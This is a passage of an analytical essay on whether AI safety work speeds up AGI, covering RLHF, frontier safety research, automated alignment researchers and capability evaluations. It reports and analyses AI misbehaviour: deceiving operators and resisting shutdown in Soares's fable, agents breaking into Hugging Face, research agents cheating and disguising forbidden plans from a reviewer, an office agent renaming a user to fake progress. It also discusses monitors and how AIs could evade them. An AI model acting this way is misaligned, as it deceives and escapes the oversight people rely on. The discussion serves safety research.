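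Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a great deal since GPT-3, and that ordinary training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had learned by imitating written examples and its own best outputs, while the newer text-davinci-003 used RLHF. Christiano thought the newer model was only modestly better. In his view, ChatGPT succeeded because it talked directly to ordinary users, was easy to try, and surprised a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought the public would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

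The comparison was imperfect because the two models may have differed in other ways, such as their training data. InstructGPT provides better evidence, which somewhat favours Habryka. Contractors preferred its answers to those of OpenAI's imitation-only model about 73% of the time, a clear advantage for a method that Christiano had described as only slightly better than imitation. But this figure doesn't measure how much better the answers were, and contractors' preferences can't show whether ChatGPT would have caught on without RLHF.

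Microsoft's Bing chatbot then seemed to offer a natural experiment. Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka argued that the unruly result wasn't a viable product. Another participant blamed poor training instead, because Bing kept repeating itself and older models without RLHF didn't. Branwen pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks reveal little about how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave, which is what a large company worries about. This is the best reason to think that RLHF mattered commercially, though the Bing example depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained it.

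The disagreement narrowed when the two men compared figures. Habryka had meant $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion, which included everything that companies like Google spend on AI. Christiano could accept an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that it would bring AGI forward by a week or two, or by less than a week if it lasted only one year, and that the release of ChatGPT as a whole had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated that the release had brought it forward by eight to sixteen weeks. He thought that money attracted by ChatGPT was aimed more directly at AGI than most AI spending, so each dollar sped it up by perhaps three to five times as much, and he gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had changed the race completely.

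Habryka soon raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, which would make it about $15 billion, after analysts at the bank UBS reported that ChatGPT had probably reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch. These are guesses from early 2023, and the later growth in AI spending doesn't show which guess was closer, because nobody can observe the same years without ChatGPT.

### Would someone else have done it?

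Christiano thought RLHF was certain to happen. John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had moved to language models after GPT-3, led the team that built ChatGPT. Christiano believed Schulman would have come up with RLHF, or something equally good, without the earlier safety work.

In *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, Conjecture objected that this treats AI research like an efficient market. Markets become efficient only when many well-informed people compete. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier, and they faced little commercial pressure. An idea that seemed obvious to one of them might not have occurred to the rest for years.

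Nearly everyone who used RLHF early on had some link to the people who developed it, so the record can't show how long the idea would have taken without them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* reported that DeepMind had presented Sparrow, a chatbot also trained with human feedback, shortly before ChatGPT came out. This appears to support Christiano, but Habryka wanted an example from people who had no connection with Christiano's circle. DeepMind had helped write the 2017 paper and had since hired Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models. Habryka didn't count Anthropic, because many of its staff came from OpenAI, or Schulman's team, because Schulman cared about safety too.

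Conjecture also warned that if every safety researcher excuses their own contribution in this way, the small speed-ups add up. That is a fair objection to an individual's excuse, but it doesn't affect Christiano's estimate of about 1%, which already counts all safety researchers together.

Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference for good or ill. Christiano answered that the main effect of almost all science and engineering is to make things happen sooner. That seems right, but it limits what his own argument can prove, because if his work brought RLHF forward by a year, it brought forward the boost to business as well as the safety benefits. The fact that others would have done the same work makes his project less important, but it doesn't make it more beneficial unless companies would have developed the profitable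 part anyway and neglected the rest. Christiano did think something like this, since he expected companies to use cruder methods that would have been harder to adapt for later safety work.

### What depends on takeoff

How much ChatGPT brought AGI forward depends on what customers, investors and rival laboratories did after its release, and what they would have done without it. Views about takeoff don't help to estimate this. Whether people expect a sudden jump or slow progress, they can believe that the speed-up was three days or three months.

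Takeoff speed matters to whether the lost time is later regained in a useful form. In Christiano's break-even case, ChatGPT caused no net loss, whether it brought AGI forward by four weeks or sixteen. If half the time is regained but later time is worth no more than time now, the loss is two weeks with Christiano's highest figure and eight with Habryka's. They therefore disagree about the size of ChatGPT's effect, but whether that effect was good or harmful depends on how much later time is worth. One reader doubted that later time would be better for safety work, since stronger AI also helps reckless people and is harder to trust.

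Takeoff speed also affects whether RLHF leads to methods that work on much stronger systems. If progress is continuous, people can watch RLHF fail gradually. As raters start to miss subtle mistakes, developers can give them AI assistants, and researchers can find out how well the assistants help. If a system suddenly becomes far more capable than its raters, nobody gets to try out such fixes beforehand.

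Christiano proposed creating such failures on purpose. Researchers would train a weak AI under an even weaker overseer until it learned to behave well at first and seize control of its own reward once it could. They could then try to prevent this. He expected the lessons to apply to stronger AIs with stronger overseers, because developers would probably still train them in much the same way. A critic answered that researchers learn most from such an experiment when the weak AI gets its abilities in the same way as a dangerous one would, and that building an AI like that advances capabilities. For example, researchers might reward the AI for exploring, so that it learns what it needs for an attack without appearing to plan one. If the experiment works, other developers also learn that rewarding exploration is powerful.

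Christiano conceded that if training on human judgements can't work at all for powerful AI, that would be a strong argument against RLHF, because most of the benefits he claimed for it wouldn't be real. But he didn't think anyone had shown that it can't work. He thought the existing arguments made it plausible that an AI would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions, but couldn't justify putting the probability of this at 90% rather than 50%.

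### What RLHF hides

A model trained to please its raters learns to avoid what looks bad to them, which isn't the same as avoiding what is bad. Critics in 2023 feared that RLHF would remove the visible signs of misalignment and thus the pressure to find a deeper solution. Christiano replied that researchers could still train models without RLHF. He said they could also have weak raters train a model and better ones check it, which would produce realistic examples of an AI misleading its judges. He didn't believe that companies without RLHF would look for a deeper solution, because they would have many cruder fixes to try first.

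Researchers have since closely studied one such failure, sycophancy, which is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when preference training makes it worse. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* is how strongly training favors high-reward answers, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

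In an invented example, a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time before training and corrects it 70% of the time. Raters slightly prefer agreement, so the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting. After training, the model agrees 41% of the time with *β* = 1 and 76% of the time with *β* = 4. Training can therefore amplify a small bias in the raters. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement in this way, and that this shifted the model's behaviour in every set-up they examined.

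*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve this, because a choice between two answers can't convey everything a rater cares about. But developers can change the reward. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty for agreement that stops training from making sycophancy worse. The penalty would not remove any sycophancy the model already had, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cautions that simple penalties work only on superficial sycophancy.

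RLHF may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of five open models, from before any fine-tuning to the finished release. Before fine-tuning, the models already deferred to false claims in a question, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. They rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every fine-tuned version did so more often, including those trained only by imitation. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may differ. Still, the result fits Christiano's view in 2023 that replacing RLHF with imitation wouldn't have made models much safer.

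### What grew out of it

Several methods now build on RLHF or replace part of it. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Some of the models that Yao and colleagues tested had been trained this way. Anthropic's constitutional AI gets many of the comparisons from another AI that follows written principles. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the raters with an automatic check, such as running a program's tests.

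These methods have similar weaknesses. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes models that learn to write long answers because raters mistake length for quality, and reasoning models that produce plausible steps that don't form a valid argument. *Deep Learning for Physicists* adds that a very capable model's knowledge may exceed that of the people rating it, so their feedback can limit it.

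Christiano began working on RLHF because he expected human judges to become inadequate. That problem seems to be arriving gradually enough for people to study it, which supports his view that progress would be gradual. But direct preference optimisation and automatic checks don't help people judge answers that nobody can verify, which is what debate is meant to do. Companies had good commercial reasons to develop those descendants of RLHF first, because they make training cheaper and improve results in mathematics.

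## Safety research on the most capable models

Debate needed far stronger models than Christiano had expected, and Anthropic believes the same is true of other safety methods. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company exists largely because safety researchers need frontier models to work on and an organisation that can build them while still putting safety first.

Safety researchers need the most capable models partly for practical reasons. Methods such as debate and constitutional AI only work on large models, so researchers can't evaluate them on small ones. Some of the worst failures may not appear until systems are close to human level. Researchers also have to see how a method's results change as models grow, because the models that worry them most don't exist yet. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models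 will produce convincing evidence of the danger. Researchers who want to retrain a model or examine its internal workings need the model itself, not just rented access to another company's.

Anthropic admitted that safety research at the frontier involves a difficult trade-off, because it may bring dangerous systems closer. The company generally kept its capabilities research private. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and began releasing Claude only when the model was less far ahead of what the public already had. These precautions limit what rivals can copy, but a company still needs investment and sales to pay for staying at the frontier.

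The argument needs three premises: important failures appear only in strong models, methods proven on one generation work on the next, and safety-minded developers have to be at the frontier to find this out. The first has some support, since the OpenAI model that kept looking for ways around its restrictions did things earlier models hadn't. But if each generation fails in new ways, researchers have less reason to think that what they learn from the latest model will apply to the next. Anthropic itself wrote that models can change suddenly and unpredictably as they grow. Frontier research is most useful when small models don't show a failure, but one strong model resembles the next closely enough for a fix to keep working.

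### Using AI to align its successors

OpenAI wanted to study capable models and also use them to do safety research. *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) described the company's plan to train models with human feedback, then train models to help people judge difficult work, and finally train models to do alignment research. OpenAI had already made some progress on the second step. One model criticized its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws in the summaries.

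OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would work for arbitrarily capable AI, but it didn't think people had to find one. People needed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than they could, and that system would then help align its successor. This approach is often called bootstrapping. Human researchers would spend more of their time reviewing the AI's research, which OpenAI believed is much easier than producing it.

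A year later, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems. Jan Leike, the head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, would lead it. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike explained that the team would train a roughly human-level AI alignment researcher and then ask it to figure out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and Leike moved to Anthropic, where he has kept working on the idea.

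The plan described ways it could fail. If AI progress turned out to have major discontinuities, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. The least capable model that could help with alignment might also be too dangerous to use before it was aligned.

Leike had raised another problem in a March 2022 post, which *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* quotes. He thought it plausible that a system very similar to the alignment helper would speed up AI progress more than it would speed up alignment, because experimental alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same tasks as other machine-learning researchers. By the time a model can help much with alignment research, it may already be automating other machine-learning research. So the plan has a large side effect on capabilities, and OpenAI has to hope that the help with alignment outweighs it.

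### Whether lessons carry over

Soares thinks the most important lessons won't carry over. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he argues that an AI's abilities will generalise further than its alignment. He expects that a team will eventually build an AI whose abilities extend far beyond the situations it met in training, enough to master physics, biotechnology and psychology. The good behaviour the team trained into it alongside those abilities will then turn out to have been shallow. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

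He illustrates it with a fictional company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in many video games and simulations. The AI pursues goals that its operators describe in English. It lets designated characters remove it from a game, it doesn't strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and it gives the right answers to moral dilemmas. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI suddenly becomes much more capable. OpenMind had also trained it to avoid the reasoning error of convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely. This correction holds up well in new situations, but the AI's willingness to be shut down does not, and it starts deceiving its operators when that is useful.

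Soares thinks training will improve an AI's reasoning more reliably than it will instil the goals its makers prefer. Bad reasoning hurts performance on almost any task, so training on many tasks teaches an AI the same lessons about accurate thinking again and again. No similar pressure pushes it towards those goals. A capable AI also has a reason to resist shutdown whatever its goals are, since it can't achieve them once it is off. Soares compares the problem to human evolution. Natural selection gave humans hunger and sexual desire because these helped them pass on their genes. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand this, but they invented condoms rather than adopting the spread of their genes as their goal.

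Even if progress is gradual, an AI could behave well until it can hide everything it does, as in an example from Yudkowsky. Anthropic acknowledged a similar risk in a 2023 statement, warning that in the most pessimistic scenarios, where alignment is practically impossible, everything may look fine until very powerful systems exist. It hopes interpretability will help researchers distinguish a safe model from one that is only pretending to be safe, which it calls nearly impossible by other means.

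Yudkowsky adds that if developers misjudge the first system able to take over, nobody will be able to correct the mistake, so they can't improve the design by studying its failure, as engineers usually do. They have to run all their tests on systems that couldn't take over, and the results have to hold for one that can. Soares follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if the chance that it kills more than a billion people is below 50%, so neither is demanding a proof of safety.

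One answer from people who expect lessons to transfer is that larger models should learn human values more easily. Anthropic points out that language models learn a lot about those values from the text they're trained on, and it expects larger models to understand them more accurately. Soares is unimpressed, because a model can know the right answer to a moral question without caring about it. He said in advance that he wouldn't count good performance on such questions as evidence that alignment is easy.

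He admits that this makes his view hard to test. He expects sceptics to stay sceptical until it is too late, because people have already seen most of the warning signs he expects. He says a better understanding of how intelligence works could change his mind, and so might seeing AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a left turn, though he can't yet say which thresholds. These criteria are of little use to a developer who has to decide this year whether to train a larger model.

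*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets his argument against the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and is mostly pessimistic. It traces part of the disagreement to how much supervision each side imagines, which seems right. If people keep checking an AI's work as it moves into new areas, they can correct its values there too. An AI that learns on its own can still see when a plan has failed, but nobody tells it when a plan was morally wrong. Results from frontier research are therefore more likely to transfer to a successor that developers use in much the same way, under supervision, than to one they leave to work alone for weeks.

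Another answer is that no single alignment method has to last. In the discussion of Soares's post *A note about differential technological development*, one commenter proposed the term "alignment escape velocity". Researchers would need only methods good enough to align the next generation of AI, and could use that generation to develop methods for the following one, as long as alignment stayed ahead of capabilities. The commenter expected at least a few years between an AI with the abilities of a village idiot and one that matched the mathematician John von Neumann, which would leave time for several rounds. But they also thought that staying ahead would in practice mean agreeing not to build anything more powerful than people know how to align.

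There is now some direct evidence, and it is mixed. Pachocki reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't try to manipulate people into letting them in, which was a limit from their training. They broke other limits, although OpenAI had taught the values behind them in different settings. Pachocki says OpenAI's method of rewarding good behaviour works well in the average case but depends heavily on which situations the training covers. Developers can also train a model from the start on text chosen to give it good values, but Pachocki worries that later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend its well-meaning thoughts until they justify whatever achieves the goal. Both problems are milder than the one Soares predicts, and developers saw them in time to study them, but in both cases alignment failed to keep up with ability.

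### A monitor tested on the wrong model

A hypothetical example shows how much the gap between the model researchers test and the model they fear matters. Suppose researchers build a monitor that reads an AI's work and flags sabotage. They test it on a model they have trained to misbehave, and it misses 5% of attempts. Suppose also that each new generation of models hides its actions better, doubling the share of attempts the monitor misses, and that an AI must get past the monitor three times to do serious damage.

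| Generations since the monitor's last test | Attempts missed | Chance of getting past it three times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 40% | 6.4% |
| 4 | 80% | 51% |

If the dangerous model is one generation ahead, the monitor almost always works. Four generations ahead, the AI is slightly more likely than not to beat it. (The last column treats the three attempts as independent, which is generous, because an AI that has found a blind spot can use it every time.)

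The table doesn't show how much time passes between generations. As with corrections between releases, the speed of progress matters only if new generations arrive faster than researchers can retest the monitor. Under Yudkowsky's assumptions, the share of missed attempts would instead stay near 5% until the AI understood the monitor, then jump to 100%. Testing on the previous generation would then falsely reassure researchers, even if the generations were ten years apart.

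Building a frontier model for safety research may do good only if the results transfer. Suppose that building it advances AI by a year, that half of that year is regained later (*c* = 0.5), and that later time is worth 1.5 times as much as time now (*v* = 1.5). Before counting the benefit of the research, the net value is 0.5 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.25. If the research is worth half a year of preparation when its results transfer (*b* = 0.5) and nothing when they don't, the total is +0.25 with transfer and −0.25 without it, so the project is worth doing if transfer is more likely than not.

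But results that don't transfer can do harm, because a company may rely on them and release something it would otherwise have kept back. This makes *b* negative. If *b* is −0.25, the total when transfer fails is −0.5, and the chance of transfer has to be above two-thirds for the work to help on balance. The conclusion changes even though speed and late-time value are the same in every version of this example.

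### Work that can't wait for a final sprint

Even if the lessons transfer, Soares doubts that people could learn enough of them near the end. His post gives a simple model in which aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that many people can work on at once, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four long projects that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves too little time for the long projects, even if that research completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

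The 25-year projects represent the search for the right concepts. Soares thinks theoretical understanding comes in steps that depend on each other, and sometimes has to wait for a new generation of researchers who aren't attached to the old ideas. Frontier safety research mostly offers the chance to observe how current models behave, which is easier to divide among many people.

Extra researchers can't speed up this kind of work, so *v* is 1. But the model is less decisive than it looks because it sets *c* to zero. If half the lost time is recovered instead, the two-year speed-up takes away only one year and the long projects finish just in time, but with a three-year speed-up they finish too late.

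Commenters questioned whether alignment has to be done step by step. One noted that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics or theory, while engineers can divide their work well enough that wartime governments have sped up technology enormously. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another commenter wondered whether building AGI also takes long step-by-step projects. If it doesn't, new people and money speed up AGI much more than they speed up the hard part of alignment, so any work that attracts them is more dangerous.

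A third commenter had a better objection, based on interpretability. People can mostly make sense of the basic features that deeper networks detect when trained on a large collection of photographs, but not those that small networks detect when trained on handwritten digits. So a long chain of research may stall until a good enough model exists, however much time people have. Someone who accepts Soares's point about serial work would then have to ask at which level of capability researchers learn the most for each year used up. Anthropic could accept that question and still disagree with Soares about the answer.

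AIs doing research might shorten the long projects by thinking faster than humans, so work that would take people 25 years could take less time. Adding more AIs may not help as much. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* proposes that research is limited by the amount of effort available or by the ability to divide, coordinate and combine it, whichever is scarcer. This limit would also slow capabilities research, so it doesn't clearly favour either safety or capabilities.

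### What automated researchers achieved in 2026

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested part of the bootstrapping plan in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair ten known faults in small open models (about two to seven billion parameters). The faults included deception, sycophancy, power seeking and making up facts.

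Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could build on each other's results. They weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or use test questions as training data. A method failed if it clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

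For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to 100% a method closed on each test, so raising a model's score from 60% to 80% closed half the gap. They used three to five tests for each fault and took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The agents therefore had to reduce the fault itself, because improving on only one test would leave their score at zero.

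Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also helped on a test the agents had never seen. The methods kept working on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly every case they reduced bad behaviour in long simulated conversations designed to provoke it.

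The comparison with people was uneven. The 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it after seeing how it performed. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average, but their figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest either. The difference in cost is perhaps more informative, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person.

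The transfer result is encouraging, but only for a small increase in scale. A model 4.7 times as large is a modest step compared with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which Anthropic attributes mostly to about 250 times as much computing power. Size and computing power are different measures, but the difference in scale is still clear. None of the models was capable enough for Soares's argument to apply. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which Pachocki says tends to distort good values.

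In an experiment closer to what OpenAI had planned, they had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model (158 to Sonnet's 156 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities). After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. This is the best evidence so far that a model can help align a somewhat stronger successor. But the early version had already had some training in good behaviour, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet was trying to fix.

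The experiment also complicates the case for frontier research. The agents repaired small models that anyone can download, so a good deal of useful safety work doesn't require studying a frontier model. But the agents themselves ran on a very capable model, and nobody knows how well a weaker one would have done.

Soares could point out that the agents mostly did work that can be divided up. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one existing approach, and on power seeking, 95% used preference training. When Chen and colleagues made some agents keep only unusual ideas, another model rated the winning ideas as more original than the human ones. One of the two winning ideas did much better in the simulated conversations, and the other did worse. A new way to train a model also isn't a new theory of what makes minds pursue goals.

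All ten faults have tests that show whether a repair worked. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that for alignment questions without such tests, AI-generated research will contain errors that nobody notices. The pressure to satisfy human reviewers leaves the errors they are worst at spotting, which may look nothing like human mistakes. Copies of one model are likely to make the same errors, so a second copy's agreement adds little evidence that the work is correct. This is the case in the earlier calculation where *b* is negative and people are wrongly confident that the next model is safe.

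The agents showed the problem on a small scale. A monitor caught them cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Usually an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but a few disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of these attempts became a reported result, and Chen and colleagues say the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. They also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, because some of the harder faults may only appear during days of independent work, which would make every experiment slow.

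### Wanting capable models and a slowdown

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's concrete progress on alignment and monitoring had generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". His examples are RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring, which means monitoring a model's written reasoning. This monitoring depends on OpenAI training the model on its results without rewarding or penalizing the written reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look good.

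This supports Anthropic's premise that some safety methods can't exist before the models do. It is weaker support for speeding up, because the advance that made the monitoring possible also created the danger being monitored. Within two years, Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on the monitoring less and less, even without a sudden leap in capabilities. He attributes this both to changes in the models' abilities and to the way they now work. Their reasoning is mixed with messages to people, other AIs and software tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. He hopes to repair the method, partly by training monitors that inspect the network's internals directly.

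Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share a minimum standard of safety, and wants governments or outside auditors to enforce such standards. OpenAI had paused some training that summer, but it is still trying to build an automated AI researcher, which Pachocki wants to use on the alignment problem.

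These positions are compatible if one separates how capable a model is from how quickly the next one arrives. Researchers who need a strong model to study can keep studying the one they have. The frontier argument gave OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to build models like today's, but not to replace them within months, before researchers have learned what they can from them. Christiano's calculation supports the same conclusion, since the value of late time no longer favours a speed-up once the late period has begun. Pachocki doesn't use these terms, but he writes as though that period has started.

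His main reason to keep training smarter models quickly is defence. He thinks developers will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and to stop rogue agents that other people's models produce. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, since the remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument isn't circular for one company facing careless rivals, but it becomes circular when every company reasons this way, because each one's defensive model is then a threat that the others have to prepare for. The argument also has little to do with whether safety research needs frontier models, since a company that had learned everything it needed from its present model could still feel obliged to train the next one for defence.

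Pachocki gives a similar reason for OpenAI's focus on AI that improves AI. He believes it is the only way to stay at the frontier, though he doesn't think researchers as a whole should greatly accelerate the field. OpenAI is nevertheless accelerating. Kahn reports that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by its human researchers, while the company acknowledged that it doesn't yet know how to get all the way to aligned, self-improving AI safely.

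## Measuring and publishing what AI systems can do

Enforcing the kind of minimum safety standard Pachocki wants requires knowing what the latest models can do. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and with longer evaluations of how far a model gets on a dangerous or valuable task. Publishing the results can reduce risk, because governments can write rules that fit the real dangers and developers can prepare precautions before a model needs them. It can also speed up AI development. An investor who learns that a model can do part of an accountant's job may fund a better one, and researchers who see where a model fails know what to fix next.

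Developers openly use benchmarks as targets. In *OpenHands*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a free platform for building AI agents that write code, run commands and browse the web. They tested their agents on 15 benchmarks. On one, which asks an agent to repair a faulty function, their agent fixed 79.3% of the bugs. They wrote that 100% was entirely feasible and that they would try to reach it in later versions.

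### Christiano's case for publishing

In July 2023, Christiano argued that publishing what AI systems can and can't do makes catastrophe much less likely, even if it attracts more investment. At the time he ran the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. The team was testing whether agents built from language models were capable enough to be dangerous, and it wanted a public discussion of how much to reveal. Christiano favoured sharing the tasks, the scores and descriptions of what agents do well and badly. He was also willing to share small improvements in agent design where they were hard to separate from the results.

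Christiano's main worry was that people would be taken by surprise. A company bases its security against model theft partly on what a thief could do with the model, so a company that underestimates its model will guard it too lightly. Even a cautious developer can make this mistake, for instance by assuming that a model can't tell a test from real use. Christiano also expected governments to respond mainly to evidence of dangerous capabilities, unless something more dramatic happened first, such as an AI taking over a data centre. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

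He thought the speed-up would be much smaller. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mostly inform outsiders. The companies pushing hardest were already short of chips and trained people, so more enthusiasm wouldn't speed them up much. Recent progress had also come mostly from scale and efficiency, which don't require detailed knowledge of a model's weaknesses. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5–10 times as large as the harm from acceleration.

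That ratio depends partly on his view of takeoff, because he expects some of the lost time to be regained later, when it is worth more. With the invented figures from the frontier-model example (*c* = 0.5 and *v* = 1.5), a year of speed-up loses a quarter of a year of preparation. If none of the time is regained, the loss is a full year, four times as much, and the ratio falls from 5–10 to 1.25–2.5, which still favors publishing. To argue against publishing, someone who expects a sudden jump therefore has to dispute the benefits, by arguing that tests on today's models give no warning of the jump or that nobody would act on the warning.

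How researchers publish their results also affects how much harm the measurements do. One reader of Christiano's argument worried that laboratories would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous capabilities, and suggested releasing only the highest score on each task, without each model's results. The evaluations team replied that it had published only how many agents completed each task, which also makes it harder to compare companies.

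### Dry tinder and readable steps

Christiano was especially relaxed about information that might improve language-model agents, partly because of overhang, meaning abilities that existing models have but nobody has drawn out. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and agents turned out to matter a lot, a little extra money could suddenly make AI much more capable. He called this "dry tinder". Some investment in agents at that point would use up the easy improvements while models were still fairly weak.

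Christiano also thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. A program such as AutoGPT, popular in 2023, has a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out. The model picks steps that a person would approve of, so nobody has to reduce the goal to a score that the system could learn to game. People can read the steps and intervene between them. And if a good agent design gets more out of a weak model, developers can reach any given level of capability with weaker models, which he thought were less likely to deceive anyone than a single large model trained to do everything.

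He tentatively guessed that faster progress on agents was good overall, but he strongly discouraged anyone from pursuing it as safety work, because capabilities researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

Oliver Habryka objected that agents wouldn't stay like this. He said AutoGPT barely worked, and he knew of hardly any task where splitting a problem among separate copies of a model worked better than a well-written prompt. Another commenter suggested Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent that depended on several such components, and Habryka agreed it was a good example. But he expected companies to train agents end to end, rewarding a model for completing whole tasks in complicated environments and letting it work out how to do them. He considered this one of the worst ways for AI to develop, because the resulting systems would be hard to inspect or align.

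Christiano offered to bet on his predictions. He expected models to gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools, compared with answering at once. He gave even odds that splitting up a problem, with each part of the system seeing only its own piece, would help about as much as written reasoning does. He guessed that end-to-end training would add little, probably less than RLHF had. He thought reinforcement learning was about as safe as having the model imitate people if an overseer judges each action on its merits, rather than rewarding the model for the action's consequences.

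Habryka's forecast of how companies would train agents has held up better than Christiano's. Much of the training now rewards results, such as a program that passes its tests. Christiano was right that written reasoning and tools would become more important, and for a while OpenAI could rely on reading that reasoning to monitor its models. But Pachocki reports that newer models can do more without writing anything out, which is close to what Habryka predicted.

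Splitting problems up has a mixed record. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) tested two kinds of agent in a simulated office, both using GPT-4o. A single agent completed 8.6% of the tasks, while a system that delegated work between several agents completed 4.0%, partly because the browsing agent kept losing track of what it had already done. This is one comparison using a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about later systems, but it doesn't support the idea that delegation was an easy gain that only needed investment.

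Christiano also suggested that agents might become as useful as people before they showed any serious cheating on their objectives. In the same office, one agent couldn't find the colleague it had to question, so it renamed another user to match that colleague. The trick was clumsy and harmed nobody, but the agents there failed most of their tasks, so some cheating appeared before they were as useful as people.

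Even so, Habryka thought that sharing information about capabilities was probably good. Christiano agreed that a person could reject everything he had said about agents and still accept his case for measurement.

### Cotra's survey

In *Two New Requests for Proposals* (Cotra, 2023), Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw grants at the funder Open Philanthropy, offered to fund benchmarks that test language-model agents on difficult real-world tasks, and research that studied or forecast the effects of language models more broadly. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but she thought the benefits outweighed that harm. The work could convince people that AI was advancing quickly, if it was, and make it possible to tie precautions to what models can do.

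Before going ahead, Cotra checked whether others agreed. When many people could each take a risky action on their own, the one who most overrates it is likely to act, even if nearly everyone else sees the danger. This is called the unilateralist's curse. Cotra emailed 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on reducing existential risk from AI for several years. She looked for people with views of their own and tried to include academics, policy specialists, AI company staff and people from MIRI.

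*Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) reports that 30 of the 47 replied. Asked whether the funding would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else Cotra could do with her time, they answered as follows.

| Answer | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

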